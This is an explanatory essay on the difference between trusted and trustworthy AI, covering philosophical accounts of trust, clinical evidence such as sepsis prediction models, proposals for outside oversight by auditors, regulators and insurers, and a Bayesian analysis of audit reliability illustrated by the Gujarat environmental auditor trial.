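# Trusted and Trustworthy AI: What Professional Bodies, Regulators and Insurers Can Establish

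## What is the difference between a trusted and a trustworthy AI system?

Trust in artificial intelligence (AI) is the attitude of people who rely on an AI system and accept that its mistakes can harm them. A system is trustworthy if it deserves that trust for a given task. A system can be trusted without being trustworthy, or trustworthy without being trusted. One doctor may rely on a diagnostic program that misses most of the cases it should catch, while another ignores a program that works well. Since few users can examine a system themselves, some computer scientists and policymakers have proposed that independent outsiders, such as auditors, professional bodies, regulators and insurers, should establish which systems deserve trust.

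Philosophers first drew the distinction for people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* entry, most of them treat trust as a kind of reliance with an added element. To rely on something is to act on the expectation that it will work. People are disappointed when an alarm clock they rely on breaks, but they may feel betrayed when a friend lets them down. On an influential view, this possibility of betrayal distinguishes trust from mere reliance. Philosophers disagree about what the added element is (goodwill, a moral commitment, an interest in maintaining the relationship) and about whether anyone can trust a machine in this full sense. The dispute about machines matters less in a hospital, because misplaced reliance on a machine can injure a patient as surely as misplaced trust can.

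*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) adapts these ideas to software. It uses the word "contract" for a stated thing that the system will do, such as predicting correctly or treating people of different races alike. A system is trustworthy to a contract if it is capable of keeping it. A person trusts the system to that contract if they believe it has this capability and accept vulnerability to what it does. A person who sees no risk is therefore not trusting the system. Without a contract, "trustworthy" has no definite meaning, because the same program may predict well on average but badly for one group of patients.

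In this scheme, trust is warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. The proposed test is to measure how much people trust the system, make the system better or worse, and then measure their trust again. Their trust was warranted to the extent that it changes with the system. If it doesn't change, it came from something else, perhaps an attractive screen design. Jacovi and colleagues cite a case in which an interface raised doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly raising their accuracy. They accept the odd consequence that a person can have unwarranted trust in a system that works perfectly well, in which case only luck keeps the person from being let down.

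Philosophers distinguish justified trust, which rests on good evidence, from well-grounded trust, which is placed in something that really is trustworthy. A careful buyer can have good evidence for trusting an AI system that is not trustworthy.

### Four combinations in one hospital

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and each hour of delay in treatment is associated with a 4% increase in mortality, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Suppose a hospital installs a program that reads patients' electronic records and alerts nurses when it calculates a high risk of sepsis.

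If the program is good and the staff trust it, patients get treatment sooner. If it is bad and the staff distrust it, they keep screening patients the old way, and the hospital has lost little beyond the price of the software. Hasselbalch and Søe, two writers on data ethics, describe this kind of distrust as a healthy response that opens bad practice to public scrutiny. The harm comes when trust doesn't match the quality of the system. Jacovi and colleagues call this misuse when people trust the system more than it deserves, and disuse when they trust it less.

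Misuse happens in practice. Epic, whose electronic records many US hospitals use, sold a sepsis model whose first version became one of the most widely deployed, and independent evaluations then found that it performed poorly. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* reports earlier research on admitted patients in which the model, at its standard settings, caught 33% of sepsis cases and only 12% of its alerts were correct. A nurse who took the absence of an alert as reassurance would have been wrong about two in three septic patients. Wide installation shows that hospitals relied on the model, but it does not prove that nurses trusted it, since they may have had no say in the purchase. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* points out that hospitals commonly install such tools without checking them on their own patients.

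The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build up the product's credibility. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among the very experienced. The product was a simulation, so the figures do not carry over directly to a working clinic. Still, its short but perfect record looked like a decent reason to trust it, and that record misled most of the radiologists.

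Disuse leaves fewer traces, because nobody files an incident report about advice that a doctor did not take. In the sepsis ward, it loses the hours of treatment that a good alert would have gained. In a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, 223 dermatologists relied more on correct AI advice than on incorrect advice, but they relied little on either. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot experiment whose participants were mostly nurses, found something closer to misuse. Participants reported lower trust in the incorrect recommendations but still accepted half of them. Clinicians' reported trust therefore seems to be a poor guide to what they do.

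In *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Starke and Ienca double the four combinations of trust and trustworthiness to eight by asking whether the person has good reasons for trusting or distrusting the system. A patient who follows a sound program merely because it is convenient will get the right drug, but will later follow an unsound program for the same reason. A single recommendation that agrees with medical guidelines is also not enough reason to trust a program in general. Starke and Ienca think such trust could be dangerous with a system like Watson for Oncology, which suggested overly aggressive cancer treatments.

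The four combinations don't show that a product like the sepsis model can deserve trust in one hospital and not in another. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the first version gave results from worse than guessing (0.47) to strong (0.83), on a scale where 0.5 equals guessing and 1 means a perfect separation of high-risk from low-risk patients. The second version scored 0.82 to 0.92 over 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems, but its performance still varied a good deal between institutions and it produced many false alarms. Even an honest verdict on the product as a whole would therefore mislead some people.

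### "Trusted" in computer security

Security engineers use the word "trusted" in a way that can confuse everyone else. In *What Is Security Engineering?*, the first chapter of a standard textbook, Ross Anderson adopts the US National Security Agency (NSA) definition, under which a trusted component is one whose failure can break the security policy, while a trustworthy component is one that won't fail. A security policy is a short statement of what a system must guarantee, for instance that two managers approve every very large payment. As an example, Anderson describes an NSA employee caught selling secret keys to a foreign diplomat in an airport toilet as "trusted but not trustworthy".

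A system is "trusted" in this sense if people depend on it, whether or not it deserves their trust. If the hospital stops its manual checks for sepsis because the program now monitors the patients, the program has become a trusted component, even if every nurse on the ward dislikes it. To an engineer, each additional trusted component is therefore another thing that can go wrong.

Anderson also notes that companies sometimes use "trusted" more loosely, to describe a system "which we can insure" or one that won't get a manager fired if somebody hacks it. He writes "approved", "insurable" or "insured" when he means those things. This distinction is useful when thinking about outside checks, because outsiders provide approval and insurance, and neither means that the system will work.

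Anderson also warns that sellers and evaluators tend to examine a product or component, while a business depends on the whole arrangement, including staff, customers and the way they use the equipment. He knows of many systems that were certified as secure on the basis of their hardware but failed badly when people used them in ways the designers had not expected.

### O'Neill's case for well-placed trust

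If trust can so easily fail to match trustworthiness, a campaign to raise trust in AI has an obvious flaw. The British philosopher Onora O'Neill made the general point in a 2013 talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, which challenged the common belief that trust has declined and that society must rebuild it. She argued that sensible people, if asked whether they trust fishmongers or schoolteachers, would reply, "To do what?" She might trust a certain teacher to teach a class to read but not to drive the school minibus. Opinion polls lose these distinctions because they average people's answers.

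O'Neill therefore calls more trust a "stupid" aim, since the people who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff trusted him. The proper aim is to trust those who are trustworthy and refuse trust to the rest, which requires judging whether the other party is competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand. Nobody can rebuild other people's trust directly, but they can be trustworthy and offer usable evidence of it. O'Neill's example is a shop that takes back socks with no questions asked. The shop makes itself vulnerable to its customers, which gives them good reason to trust it. For the sepsis program, competence and reliability are questions about the software, and honesty is a question about the company, including whether it publishes the accuracy figures.

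O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, excerpts from a series of BBC radio lectures, doubted that society needs more auditors and inspectors. She argued that two decades of targets, league tables and audits in British public services had often damaged the work they were meant to improve. The designers of these schemes chose indicators that were easy to measure, and professionals then worked to meet them. For example, a school has reason to choose the easier examination even if the syllabus is worse, and a hospital has reason to favour the procedures that shorten its waiting list fastest.

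O'Neill argues that reports of mistrust are bad evidence about trust, but then cites their growth as a sign that the new accountability had failed. This part of her argument works only against reformers who believe the polls. Her argument from perverse incentives does not depend on polls, and it applies to any scheme that would score AI systems on a fixed list of tests.

O'Neill's alternative is "intelligent accountability", in which those who must answer for their work give an account of it to independent judges with enough time and experience to weigh the evidence. Publishing everything is no substitute, because large amounts of information that nobody can check do not help readers judge. But people also need to know whether the judges are trustworthy. O'Neill raises this problem about auditors, and she thinks it has no complete answer. When people rely on an outside check, they have to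 trust the checker instead of judging the thing itself, which helps only if the checker is easier to judge.

### The proposal to bring in outsiders

The most explicit plan for giving outsiders this role in AI comes from Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, February 2020) sets out three goals: systems made reliable by technical practice, organisations made safe by management, and trust supported by independent oversight. *Governance Structures for Human-Centered AI* (Shneiderman, October 2020) lists 15 recommendations on three levels.

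| Level | Goal | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Reliable systems | Audit trails and analysis tools; software engineering workflows; verification and validation testing; bias testing; explainable user interfaces |
| Organisation | Safety culture | Leadership commitment to safety; hiring and training for safety; extensive reporting of failures and near misses; internal review boards; alignment with industry standards |
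| Industry | Trustworthy certification | Government regulation; external audits by accounting firms; compensation by insurers; civil society organisations; professional organisations and research institutes |

Shneiderman's 2021 summary in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, includes the objections to each level. Critics of the team practices call them luxuries that most software teams have no time for at the present speed of innovation. Sceptics about the organisational level expect deadlines, budgets and competition to make any commitment to safety "modest and fleeting". Shneiderman replies to the sceptics that companies could issue annual safety reports, with standard measures and independent oversight, so the organisational level already depends on the outer one.

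Shneiderman's case for placing trustworthiness at the outer level starts with a definition that his first paper borrows from the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, for whom trust grows in a community whose members behave honestly and regularly according to shared norms. If trust is social in this way, respected institutions can raise it. Shneiderman then notes that some trusted systems "may not be trustworthy" and adopts "trustworthy" as the stronger term. This step is too quick, because Fukuyama's definition gives a reason to think that oversight produces trust, but not that it makes a system trustworthy. A regulator's approval does not in itself make a sepsis program better at finding sepsis.

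The 2021 summary gives a better reason: the key to independent oversight is that it supports the responsibility and liability of people and organisations for their products. A team can test its software and a manager can promise to be careful, but someone else has to hold them accountable. A buyer can also give more weight to an outsider's evidence than to the maker's, but only if the outsider gains nothing from a favourable result. An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays may not meet that condition.

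An audit is a structured examination of a system or organisation against stated criteria, ending in a report. The NTIA, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, holds that an AI audit should at least be able to evaluate claims about a system's fitness for purpose, performance, processes and controls. Assurance is all the work of producing evidence that a system meets the claims made for it, including audits. Anderson's *Security Engineering* uses the word for the resulting estimate of the likelihood that a system will not fail in a particular way. Certification is a third party's formal statement that a product, process or person meets a standard. Legal liability is the duty to answer in law for harm, usually by paying compensation.

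Shneiderman's outer level starts with government. He argues that careful rules sped up innovation in car safety and fuel efficiency, in response to the many industry leaders and policymakers who feared that regulation would hold it back. He criticizes a US government memorandum for setting out ten principles for AI and then falling back on voluntary standards.

Accounting firms already certify that companies' financial statements are accurate and complete, and Shneiderman suggests that they could learn to review AI projects in a similar way. These firms often work closely with their clients' internal audit committees, which he sees as an advantage because it makes clients more likely to act on the firms' advice. Working so closely with clients could also be a reason to doubt the firms' independence.

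The February paper describes insurers as promoting trust "by compensating for failures". Compensation alone does not change the failure rate. The later summary describes a stronger mechanism, in which insurers set requirements that a system must meet before they will cover it, as they have long done with building codes.

Shneiderman's example for civil society is the Algorithmic Justice League, a campaign group with no formal power to inspect or certify anything. It got large technology companies to reduce gender and racial bias in their facial recognition products within two years, and its pressure influenced leading companies' decisions in spring 2020 to stop selling such products to the police. The civil society proposal is the only one of the five that the summary supports with a case of outsiders changing an AI product.

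Professional organisations and research institutes write standards and ethical principles, and Shneiderman records the most doubts about them. Industry experts often dominate the professional organisations and may push for looser standards. Academic centres have been influential, but the leading companies have far more money, systems and data. He proposes more diverse membership and open reporting, such as a public database of AI incidents. He also hoped that industry-supported research centres would help with governance. One of the two he named was OpenAI, which is now among the largest commercial developers of the systems that need oversight.

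## Can an AI system itself be trustworthy?

A proposal to certify trustworthy AI seems to assume that an AI system can deserve trust. Some philosophers deny this. They accept that a sepsis program can be accurate and that nurses may sensibly act on its alerts, but they would call such a program "reliable" and keep "trustworthy" for people and perhaps organisations. The dispute matters for oversight because it affects whether an outsider should examine the program, the way its developer works, or the conduct of the organisations that sell and use it.

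### Ryan's case against trustworthy AI

*In AI We Trust*, by the philosopher Mark Ryan (2020), starts from the principle that something can be trustworthy only if people are able to trust it. It then examines ordinary cases of trust. Someone who trusts a friend with a secret is confident that the friend will keep it, believes the friend is competent to keep it, and is vulnerable if the friend talks. The person may also feel betrayed if the secret gets out, and expects the friend to stay silent for a certain kind of reason.

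AI raises no special difficulty about confidence, competence or vulnerability. Passengers can be confident in a self-driving car, the car may drive well, and a crash would hurt them. Ryan's argument depends on betrayal and on the trusted party's reason for acting, which theories of trust disagree about.

Affective accounts require goodwill. The friend must keep the secret out of care for the person who told it, and must be moved by the thought that this person is counting on them. Ryan argues that an AI system cannot be moved in this way, because it has no conscious feelings and so nothing matters to it. Developers can program it to react as a caring friend would, but it would not care about the person.

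Normative accounts of trust hold that only someone responsible for their actions can be trustworthy. A friend trusted with a secret ought to keep it, and deserves blame for telling it without a good reason, such as reporting a kidnapping. To be trustworthy, the friend must understand the expectation, be free to break it, and be answerable for the choice. Ryan argues that an AI system cannot be trustworthy in this sense because it cannot be morally responsible for what it does.

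On rational accounts, trusting someone means predicting from the evidence that they will do as expected. These accounts require neither goodwill nor responsibility from the trusted party, so an AI system could easily qualify. Ryan thinks they describe reliance rather than trust. He borrows an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter, in which a sexist employer treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. The women can predict his behaviour and plan around it, but they do not trust him, so he would disappoint rather than betray them if he treated them badly. The rational account would have to count their reliance as trust. Ryan also cites O'Neill's point that people make peace treaties with those who have broken their trust before, so trust can go beyond what someone's record supports.

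He concludes that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it, and that "reliable AI" should replace "trustworthy AI".

Ryan limits the argument to narrow AI, which he defines as systems for specific or limited tasks, and sets general AI aside as speculative. The general-purpose models of 2026 do not fit that definition. But handling a wider range of tasks does not by itself give a model feelings or responsibility, so anyone who wants to exempt these models from the argument needs separate evidence that they have one or the other.

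Ryan also worries that calling a product trustworthy helps its maker shift the blame. Some writers hold that nobody has enough control over a learning machine to be responsible for what it does. Ryan replies that a carmaker could not deny responsibility when a software fault makes its self-driving car crash, and that it would be a good thing if responsibility made companies more cautious. This seems right about responsibility, but it does not show that the word "trustworthy" does any harm. In Ryan's own example, manufacturers were already acknowledging responsibility for their self-driving cars.

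Pepijn Al (2023), in *(E)-Trust and Its Function*, reaches a similar conclusion by asking what trust is for. Trust helps people cope with being vulnerable to one another, and for this it is important that the trusted party can respond to trust. People also trust animals and institutions, but Al answers that these could respond to trust, while narrow AI cannot. People should therefore direct their trust to those who can respond to it and be held responsible. On this view, a patient could trust the hospital but not the sepsis program.

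### Replies to the sceptics

Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, survey the attempts to answer such arguments. Some philosophers use a weaker definition of agency. Starke and colleagues give the example of the Berlin key, which nobody can remove from the lock without locking the door. The key helps make residents lock up, so they count it as an agent in a minimal sense, and an AI system as one too. On this view, a system that discriminates would give people less reason to trust its "intentions". This may be a harmless way of talking, but it does not meet Ryan's demand for responsibility, because an agent in this sense, such as a key, need not be responsible for its failures.

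Ferrario and colleagues keep the rational account and distinguish trust from reliance by monitoring. A doctor who starts using a diagnostic program checks its results. Once she is ready to rely on it without checking, she has what they call simple trust. Durán and Pozzi doubt that this is enough to separate the two, since people also stop checking things that they merely rely on. The definition also can't establish whether the program deserves the doctor's trust, because it covers only her attitude. Ferrario and colleagues add a fuller form of trust, in which the doctor also considers the program trustworthy, but that brings back the question of whether an AI system can itself be trustworthy.

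Other replies move the obligation to people. Nickel describes a doctor who lets a program estimate which patients will need intensive care after surgery. She gives the program some of her authority to decide and expects it to work as it should. Its developers have a duty to make it do so, and she trusts them through the program. Sutrop goes further, holding that talk of trust in AI is really about the people and institutions that develop, deploy and use it. Durán and Pozzi object that developers cannot always foresee what a learning system will do. This makes it hard to assign blame, but it does not make the software any better able to take the blame. Ryan could accept most of what Nickel and Sutrop say.

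### Obligations that come from a function

Some philosophers explain trustworthy AI in terms of obligations, without requiring the system to have a psychology. They hold that something is trustworthy if it is disposed strongly enough to meet its obligations, and that a machine's obligations come from its function. In the same way, a heart has no motives, but one that does not pump blood is failing to do what hearts are supposed to do.

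That function comes partly from the designer's intentions and partly from history, and history takes priority when the two conflict. Knives exist today partly because earlier knives cut well and so benefited their users. So a knife is for cutting, even if its maker intended something else.

Suppose a company designs a cancer detection program that cannot recognise the simplest tumours. The program works as its designers intended, but such programs exist because they find tumours, so this one is not trustworthy. The first version of Epic's sepsis model was not trustworthy for the same reason. Hospitals want sepsis alerts to find sepsis, and the model missed most cases among admitted patients. These judgements do not depend on whether software has feelings.

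The account also explains why different systems need different virtues. A credit-scoring program should be explainable because people whose mortgage application has failed need to know why in order to improve their credit score. A patient, by contrast, may gain little from an explanation of a complicated diagnostic program.

YouTube's recommendation system is a harder case. It survives because it keeps people watching, which brings in advertising revenue. If its function is to keep people watching, the system is highly trustworthy as long as it does so, even with conspiracy videos. Defenders of the account could say that only the function of representing the world accurately counts towards trustworthiness, as in programs that identify tumours or faces. But that would also exclude AlphaCode, whose function is to write useful computer code, and many other systems that people value for being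 useful.

A better repair may be to look at how products got their functions. Knives got theirs by benefiting their users, and it is far from obvious that holding viewers' attention benefits them. Someone would then have to decide what does benefit viewers, and the company that sells the advertising is badly placed to do so. Another difficulty is that new kinds of product have no history, so they can be judged only by the designer's intention.

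### A separate notion for AI

Another group of philosophers accepts that AI cannot deserve trust as a friend does, but proposes a second notion of trust for AI alone. They argue that policymakers need a term that covers fairness, transparency and human control as well as accuracy. Programs that detect skin cancer, for example, can match or outperform specialists in tests, yet some perform significantly worse on dark skin, and "reliability" seems too weak a word for what those programs lack.

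Under this proposal, trust in a person and trust in an AI system both require reliability and something more, and both offer some assurance to people who face a risk. The additional element is goodwill or a moral obligation in a person, and in an AI system it is a set of values that people have built into its design and use. The proposal does not extend to lifts and thermostats, because AI systems act more independently, often in ways that nobody can inspect, and their decisions have larger effects.

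Ryan's worry about blame would remain, because a company could still exploit the first definition even if there were a second. Fairness also may not need a new concept. A hospital could require equal accuracy on every skin tone, which is a more exact demand for reliability.

### Internal and external grounds for trust

Jacovi and colleagues make claims of trustworthiness exact by tying them to specific contracts, such as one for accuracy and another for equal treatment. Their account leaves out motives, because the system has no real intent and the developer's intent shows in what the system can do. They still prefer "trust" to "reliance" because people tend to attribute intentions to AI, which Ryan regards as the mistake to avoid. For a certifier, however, "trustworthy to this contract" differs little from "reliable for this task".

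A person can have two sorts of grounds for trusting that a system will keep its contract. Internal grounds (Jacovi and colleagues call them "intrinsic") come from the system's reasoning. The user must understand how the system actually reaches its results, and that process must match the user's idea of good reasoning. A doctor who cites respectable studies earns trust in a similar way. Simple software does not provide these grounds by itself, because a patient who doesn't know how a good diagnosis is made can't judge the steps, even if each one is visible.

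External grounds for trust come from behaviour, such as a doctor's long history of correct diagnoses. For AI, the evidence may be an expert's opinion, the system's performance in real use, or its results on a set of test cases. Jacovi and colleagues describe this as essentially trust in the evaluation scheme, so the scheme must be sound as well as the system. The test cases must resemble those the user will meet, and the measure must capture the contract. This can be hard for fairness, which has several formal measures that no system can satisfy all at once.

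Durán and Pozzi discuss a similar choice between transparency and computational reliabilism. Transparency means looking inside the system, for example by measuring how much each input influenced a result. In their example, a program classified a 23-year-old man from Vietnam as having a low income, although he had $14,000 in capital gains. This method showed that his marital status, relationship and education had influenced the result most, not his ethnicity or country of origin.

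Such a report can help to expose discrimination. But the tool that produces it is also software, which may be wrong or may favour the company that uses it, and a second tool used to check it could have the same faults. An explanation also does not always give a reason to believe the result. Researchers reported about 95% accuracy for a program that classified people as criminals from photographs of their faces. A judge who learned that the program had measured the curve of a mouth would still have no good reason to convict anyone. The example is also a reason not to rely on accuracy figures alone.

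Computational reliabilism, which Durán helped to develop, justifies belief in a result by the reliability of the process that produced it, so nobody has to inspect the system's internal workings. The evidence for reliability includes the system's technical performance, its basis in established science, and other people's scrutiny of its results. For example, after an AI system from BenevolentAI identified the drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19, other researchers warned of herpes infections in certain patients, and the team became more cautious about recommending the drug for those patients.

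The formal definition requires only that a process give results of scientific value "more often than not". This standard is very low for medicine, since a program that was wrong about two patients in five could meet it. Durán and Pozzi themselves raise the case of a generally reliable program that tells a cancer patient they are healthy. They admit that evaluators are unlikely to have all the relevant evidence, and so may give too much weight to the few indicators they have.

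### What should an outsider certify?

The European Union's ethics guidelines for AI require trustworthiness of the technology itself, of the designers and organisations behind its development and use, and of the whole social and technical setting in which it operates. *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha 2019) recounts how the European Commission set up an independent High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018 and asked it for the guidelines. The group published them in April 2019, and they helped to inspire the EU's later AI Act.

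Ryan objects only to including the technology. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who was a member of the group, called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense".

The guidelines set seven requirements, which cover human control over the system, its technical soundness, the handling of data, openness about how it works, fair treatment of different groups, effects on society and the environment, and accountability. Some of what they ask for, such as accuracy and resistance to attack, concerns how the software behaves, but redress for people harmed by a system does not. For example, no test of a sepsis program could show that the hospital will compensate an injured patient. Jacovi and colleagues tried to match the items under each requirement with methods for explaining or analysing a model, but they listed no methods for three of the four items under accountability, including redress.

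Each philosophical position therefore points an outsider towards a different object:

| What can deserve trust | Who defends this | What an outsider would certify |
|---|---|---|
| The system, for a stated task | Jacovi and colleagues; the function-based account | Its behaviour, measured against its contract or function |
| The people who develop it | Nickel; Sutrop | The process by which they design, test and correct it |
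| Organisations that can answer for harm | Ryan; Al | Their conduct, including how they treat people when something goes wrong |

Evidence about one of these is weak evidence about the others. Tests on patients' records may show that the current version of a sepsis program finds most cases, but the result can go out of date when the developer changes the model or the hospital's patients change. A review of the developer's process is also relevant to later versions, although a careful team can still produce a poor model. A company's habit of reporting failures and paying for harm is a good reason to trust the company, but it does not show whether the program's alerts are correct. Testing is still useful even if Ryan is right, because people who rely on a program need evidence that it works.

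### Whether AI agents change the argument

AI agents carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. *I hope we don't do to trust what advertising has done to love* (2026) defines a system as agentic if a language model can influence what the system does next. Agents act more independently than a sepsis alert does, but acting independently does not amount to having goodwill, and nobody can make an agent pay compensation. Ryan's and Al's objections therefore still apply.

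A certifier would have to examine more than the language model. In the essay's example, a grandmother renews her passport through an AI interface, and the model is only one of several components that handle her request. *Beyond Benchmark Islands* (2026) accordingly treats trustworthiness as a property of the full deployed system: the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its prompts, its tools and its guardrails. It also rejects any single score, because two agents with the same total may have different weaknesses. If a hospital gives an agent access to a new tool, it is no longer running the system that the evaluator tested, so the hospital's conduct matters even to someone who thinks that only behaviour is worth certifying.

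Agents also rely on one another. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (2026) describes ChatDev and MetaGPT, two systems in which several agents write software together, each passing its output to the next with little checking of what the output means. The paper calls this agent–agent trust. Since an agent has nothing to lose from bad code, this is closer to the security engineer's sense of "trusted", in that the first agent is a component whose failure can ruin the whole product. The developers and users who rely on the finished software accept the risk.

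Some advice on AI agents is about winning trust, whether or not the agent deserves it. *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (2025) recommends giving an agent a name that is easy to remember and pronounce, and lists the agent's appearance, sound and behaviour among the influences on trust. Trust that comes from a name is unwarranted in Jacovi and colleagues' sense, because it would stay the same if the agent got worse.

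*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) argues that competence at a task is no longer enough evidence to trust a system with consequential decisions. It cites aviation and carmaking, where engineers use graded levels of evidence, based on how serious a failure would be. These grades allowed evidence to carry over between products and organisations. Similar arrangements for AI agents are only beginning to appear.

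## When does an outside check give good grounds for trust?

A hospital that buys a sepsis program can't tell by looking at it how many patients it will miss. The seller's assurances are little help, because the seller of a bad program would give the same ones. The hospital will eventually learn how good the program is by using it, but if the program is bad, patients will be harmed in the meantime. The hospital could test the program on its own records first, and probably should, but a small hospital may lack the staff. A competent outsider who examines the program once and reports to everyone can spare thousands of buyers the same work.

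Many markets already rely on outside checks. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) point out in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that third-party auditors check company accounts, food, timber and carbon offsets, and that the audited company in these markets usually chooses and pays the auditor and receives the report. A buyer therefore has to ask how reliable the audit is, as well as whether the product passed.

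### What a pass is worth

Suppose 1,000 AI systems are on the market and 600 of them are safe, meaning they meet some agreed requirement. A buyer who picks one at random has a 60% chance of getting a safe one. Now a checker examines them all and passes 95% of the safe systems (570) and 5% of the unsafe ones (20). Of the 590 systems that pass, 570 are safe, so a buyer who picks at random from those has about a 97% chance of getting a safe one.

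This calculation is an application of Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a claim after new evidence:

P(safe | pass) = P(pass | safe) × P(safe) ÷ [P(pass | safe) × P(safe) + P(pass | unsafe) × P(unsafe)]

With the numbers above, this is 0.57 ÷ (0.57 + 0.02), or 0.966. If the checker is more lenient towards unsafe systems, the result changes as follows:

| Checker | Safe systems that pass | Unsafe systems that pass | Chance that a passed system is safe | Chance that a failed system is unsafe |
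|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 570 of 600 | 20 of 400 | 97% | 93% |
| Lenient | 570 of 600 | 120 of 400 | 83% | 90% |
| Passes everything | 600 of 600 | 400 of 400 | 60% | No system fails |

A pass from the last checker is worthless, although every system on the market now has a certificate. The value of a pass depends on how much more often the checker passes safe systems than unsafe ones. The strict checker passes safe systems 19 times as often, and the lenient checker only about three times as often. If a checker passes both at the same rate, the buyer learns nothing from a pass. Leniency also weakens a pass as evidence much more than it weakens a fail, so a buyer can sensibly believe a lenient checker who rejects a system while giving much less weight to the same checker's approval.

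How much a pass means also depends on how many systems in the market are safe. If only 200 of the 1,000 systems were safe, the strict checker would pass 190 safe systems and 40 unsafe ones. A system that passed would then have an 83% chance of being safe, the same as with the lenient checker in the better market. A certificate may therefore be weaker evidence in a new industry than in an established one, even if the certifier is just as careful.

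Buyers rarely know either pass rate. They can count the certificates a checker has issued, but they can't tell how many went to unsafe systems unless someone separately finds out which systems are unsafe.

### Six conditions for a useful check

Going by the arithmetic, a good check must pass unsafe systems less often than safe ones, and its results must reach people who can act on them. Six conditions cover most of what this requires: independence, competence, access, a clear standard, publication, and consequences for failing.

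An independent checker gains nothing from a favourable result. A checker who wants the same client's business next year has a reason to pass an unsafe system. The buyer sees only the certificate, so they can't tell a lenient pass from a strict one.

An independent checker can still be incompetent. Someone who can't recognise a dangerous sepsis program may, by honest mistake, pass unsafe programs and fail safe ones. In the extreme case, the checker does no better than a coin toss, passing half of the safe systems and half of the unsafe ones. A pass then leaves the buyer with the same 60% probability that the system is safe as before the check.

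Access means being able to examine whatever the checker needs to apply that competence, such as the version customers use, the test data, the failure records and the staff. If the developer decides what to show, an expert may see only the parts that work, and safe and unsafe systems will look alike. Advance notice can have a similar effect, since a factory that knows when an inspector will come can switch on its pollution controls just for that day.

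Without a clear standard, nobody knows what passing a check means. One checker might approve a sepsis program because it finds most cases, while another rejects it because most of its alerts are false. Both could defend their verdicts, and the developer would hire the first. But even a clear standard can leave out the danger that matters, as O'Neill's objection to fixed indicators suggests.

Publishing the results of checks matters most when a system fails. Suppose an unsafe system has a 5% chance of passing any one check, and its developer commissions five checks from different firms but shows buyers only a pass. If the firms' errors are unrelated, the system has about a 23% chance of getting at least one pass. If every developer does this, a pass raises the chance that a system is safe from 60% to about 87%, rather than the 97% it would reach with a single check, even though each firm is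 as strict as before. If developers had to disclose every check they commissioned, buyers could take the failures into account.

Finally, failing the check must have consequences for the developer. If a system that fails stays on sale unchanged, the check protects only buyers who read the report and have an alternative. A regulator that can stop the sale, or a large customer that will refuse to buy, gives the developer a reason to fix the problem. Checkers must face consequences too, because a firm that loses nothing when it passes an unsafe system has little reason to check carefully.

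### The trial of environmental auditors in Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues tested several of these conditions together by checking the work of environmental auditors in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, a scheme introduced by the state's High Court has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Auditors visit each plant in three seasons, measure pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases, and send a report to the plant and the state regulator.

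The scheme had sensible safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But the plants hired and paid the auditors, and hardly anyone checked the auditors' work. The regulator thought the reports so unreliable that it reviewed them mostly as a formality.

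The two-year trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. The researchers randomly assigned about half to a treatment group. Plants in the control group continued to choose and pay their own auditors. They reported paying about 24,000 rupees (nearly $500 at the time) for an audit, but the researchers estimated the true cost of auditing a textile plant at about 40,000. At the price plants paid, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

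For the treatment group, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They came unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. Auditors knew that these "backchecks" could happen but not where.
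- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also visited a sample of control plants, so that the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups. The control auditors had reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit for dust in chimney gases. They had reported 73% of plants as just within it, with readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. Of the colleges' own readings, 59% exceeded the limit.

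If we treat the backchecks as accurate, these figures allow a rough version of the Bayes calculation. Only 41% of the control plants met the dust limit. Even if the auditors passed every one of those, they must also have passed about 88% of the plants that broke it. A pass therefore raised the chance that a plant met the limit from 41% to 44% at most. The audit system was official and had qualified inspectors and a threat of disqualification, but its passes gave little more information than those of a checker who passes everything.

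Across all pollutants, 29% of the control group's audit readings falsely showed compliance, and the new arrangement reduced such false reports by about 80%. By the same reasoning as before, a compliant reading raised the chance of true compliance from 56% to at most 66% in the control group, and from about 62% to at most 92% in the treatment group.

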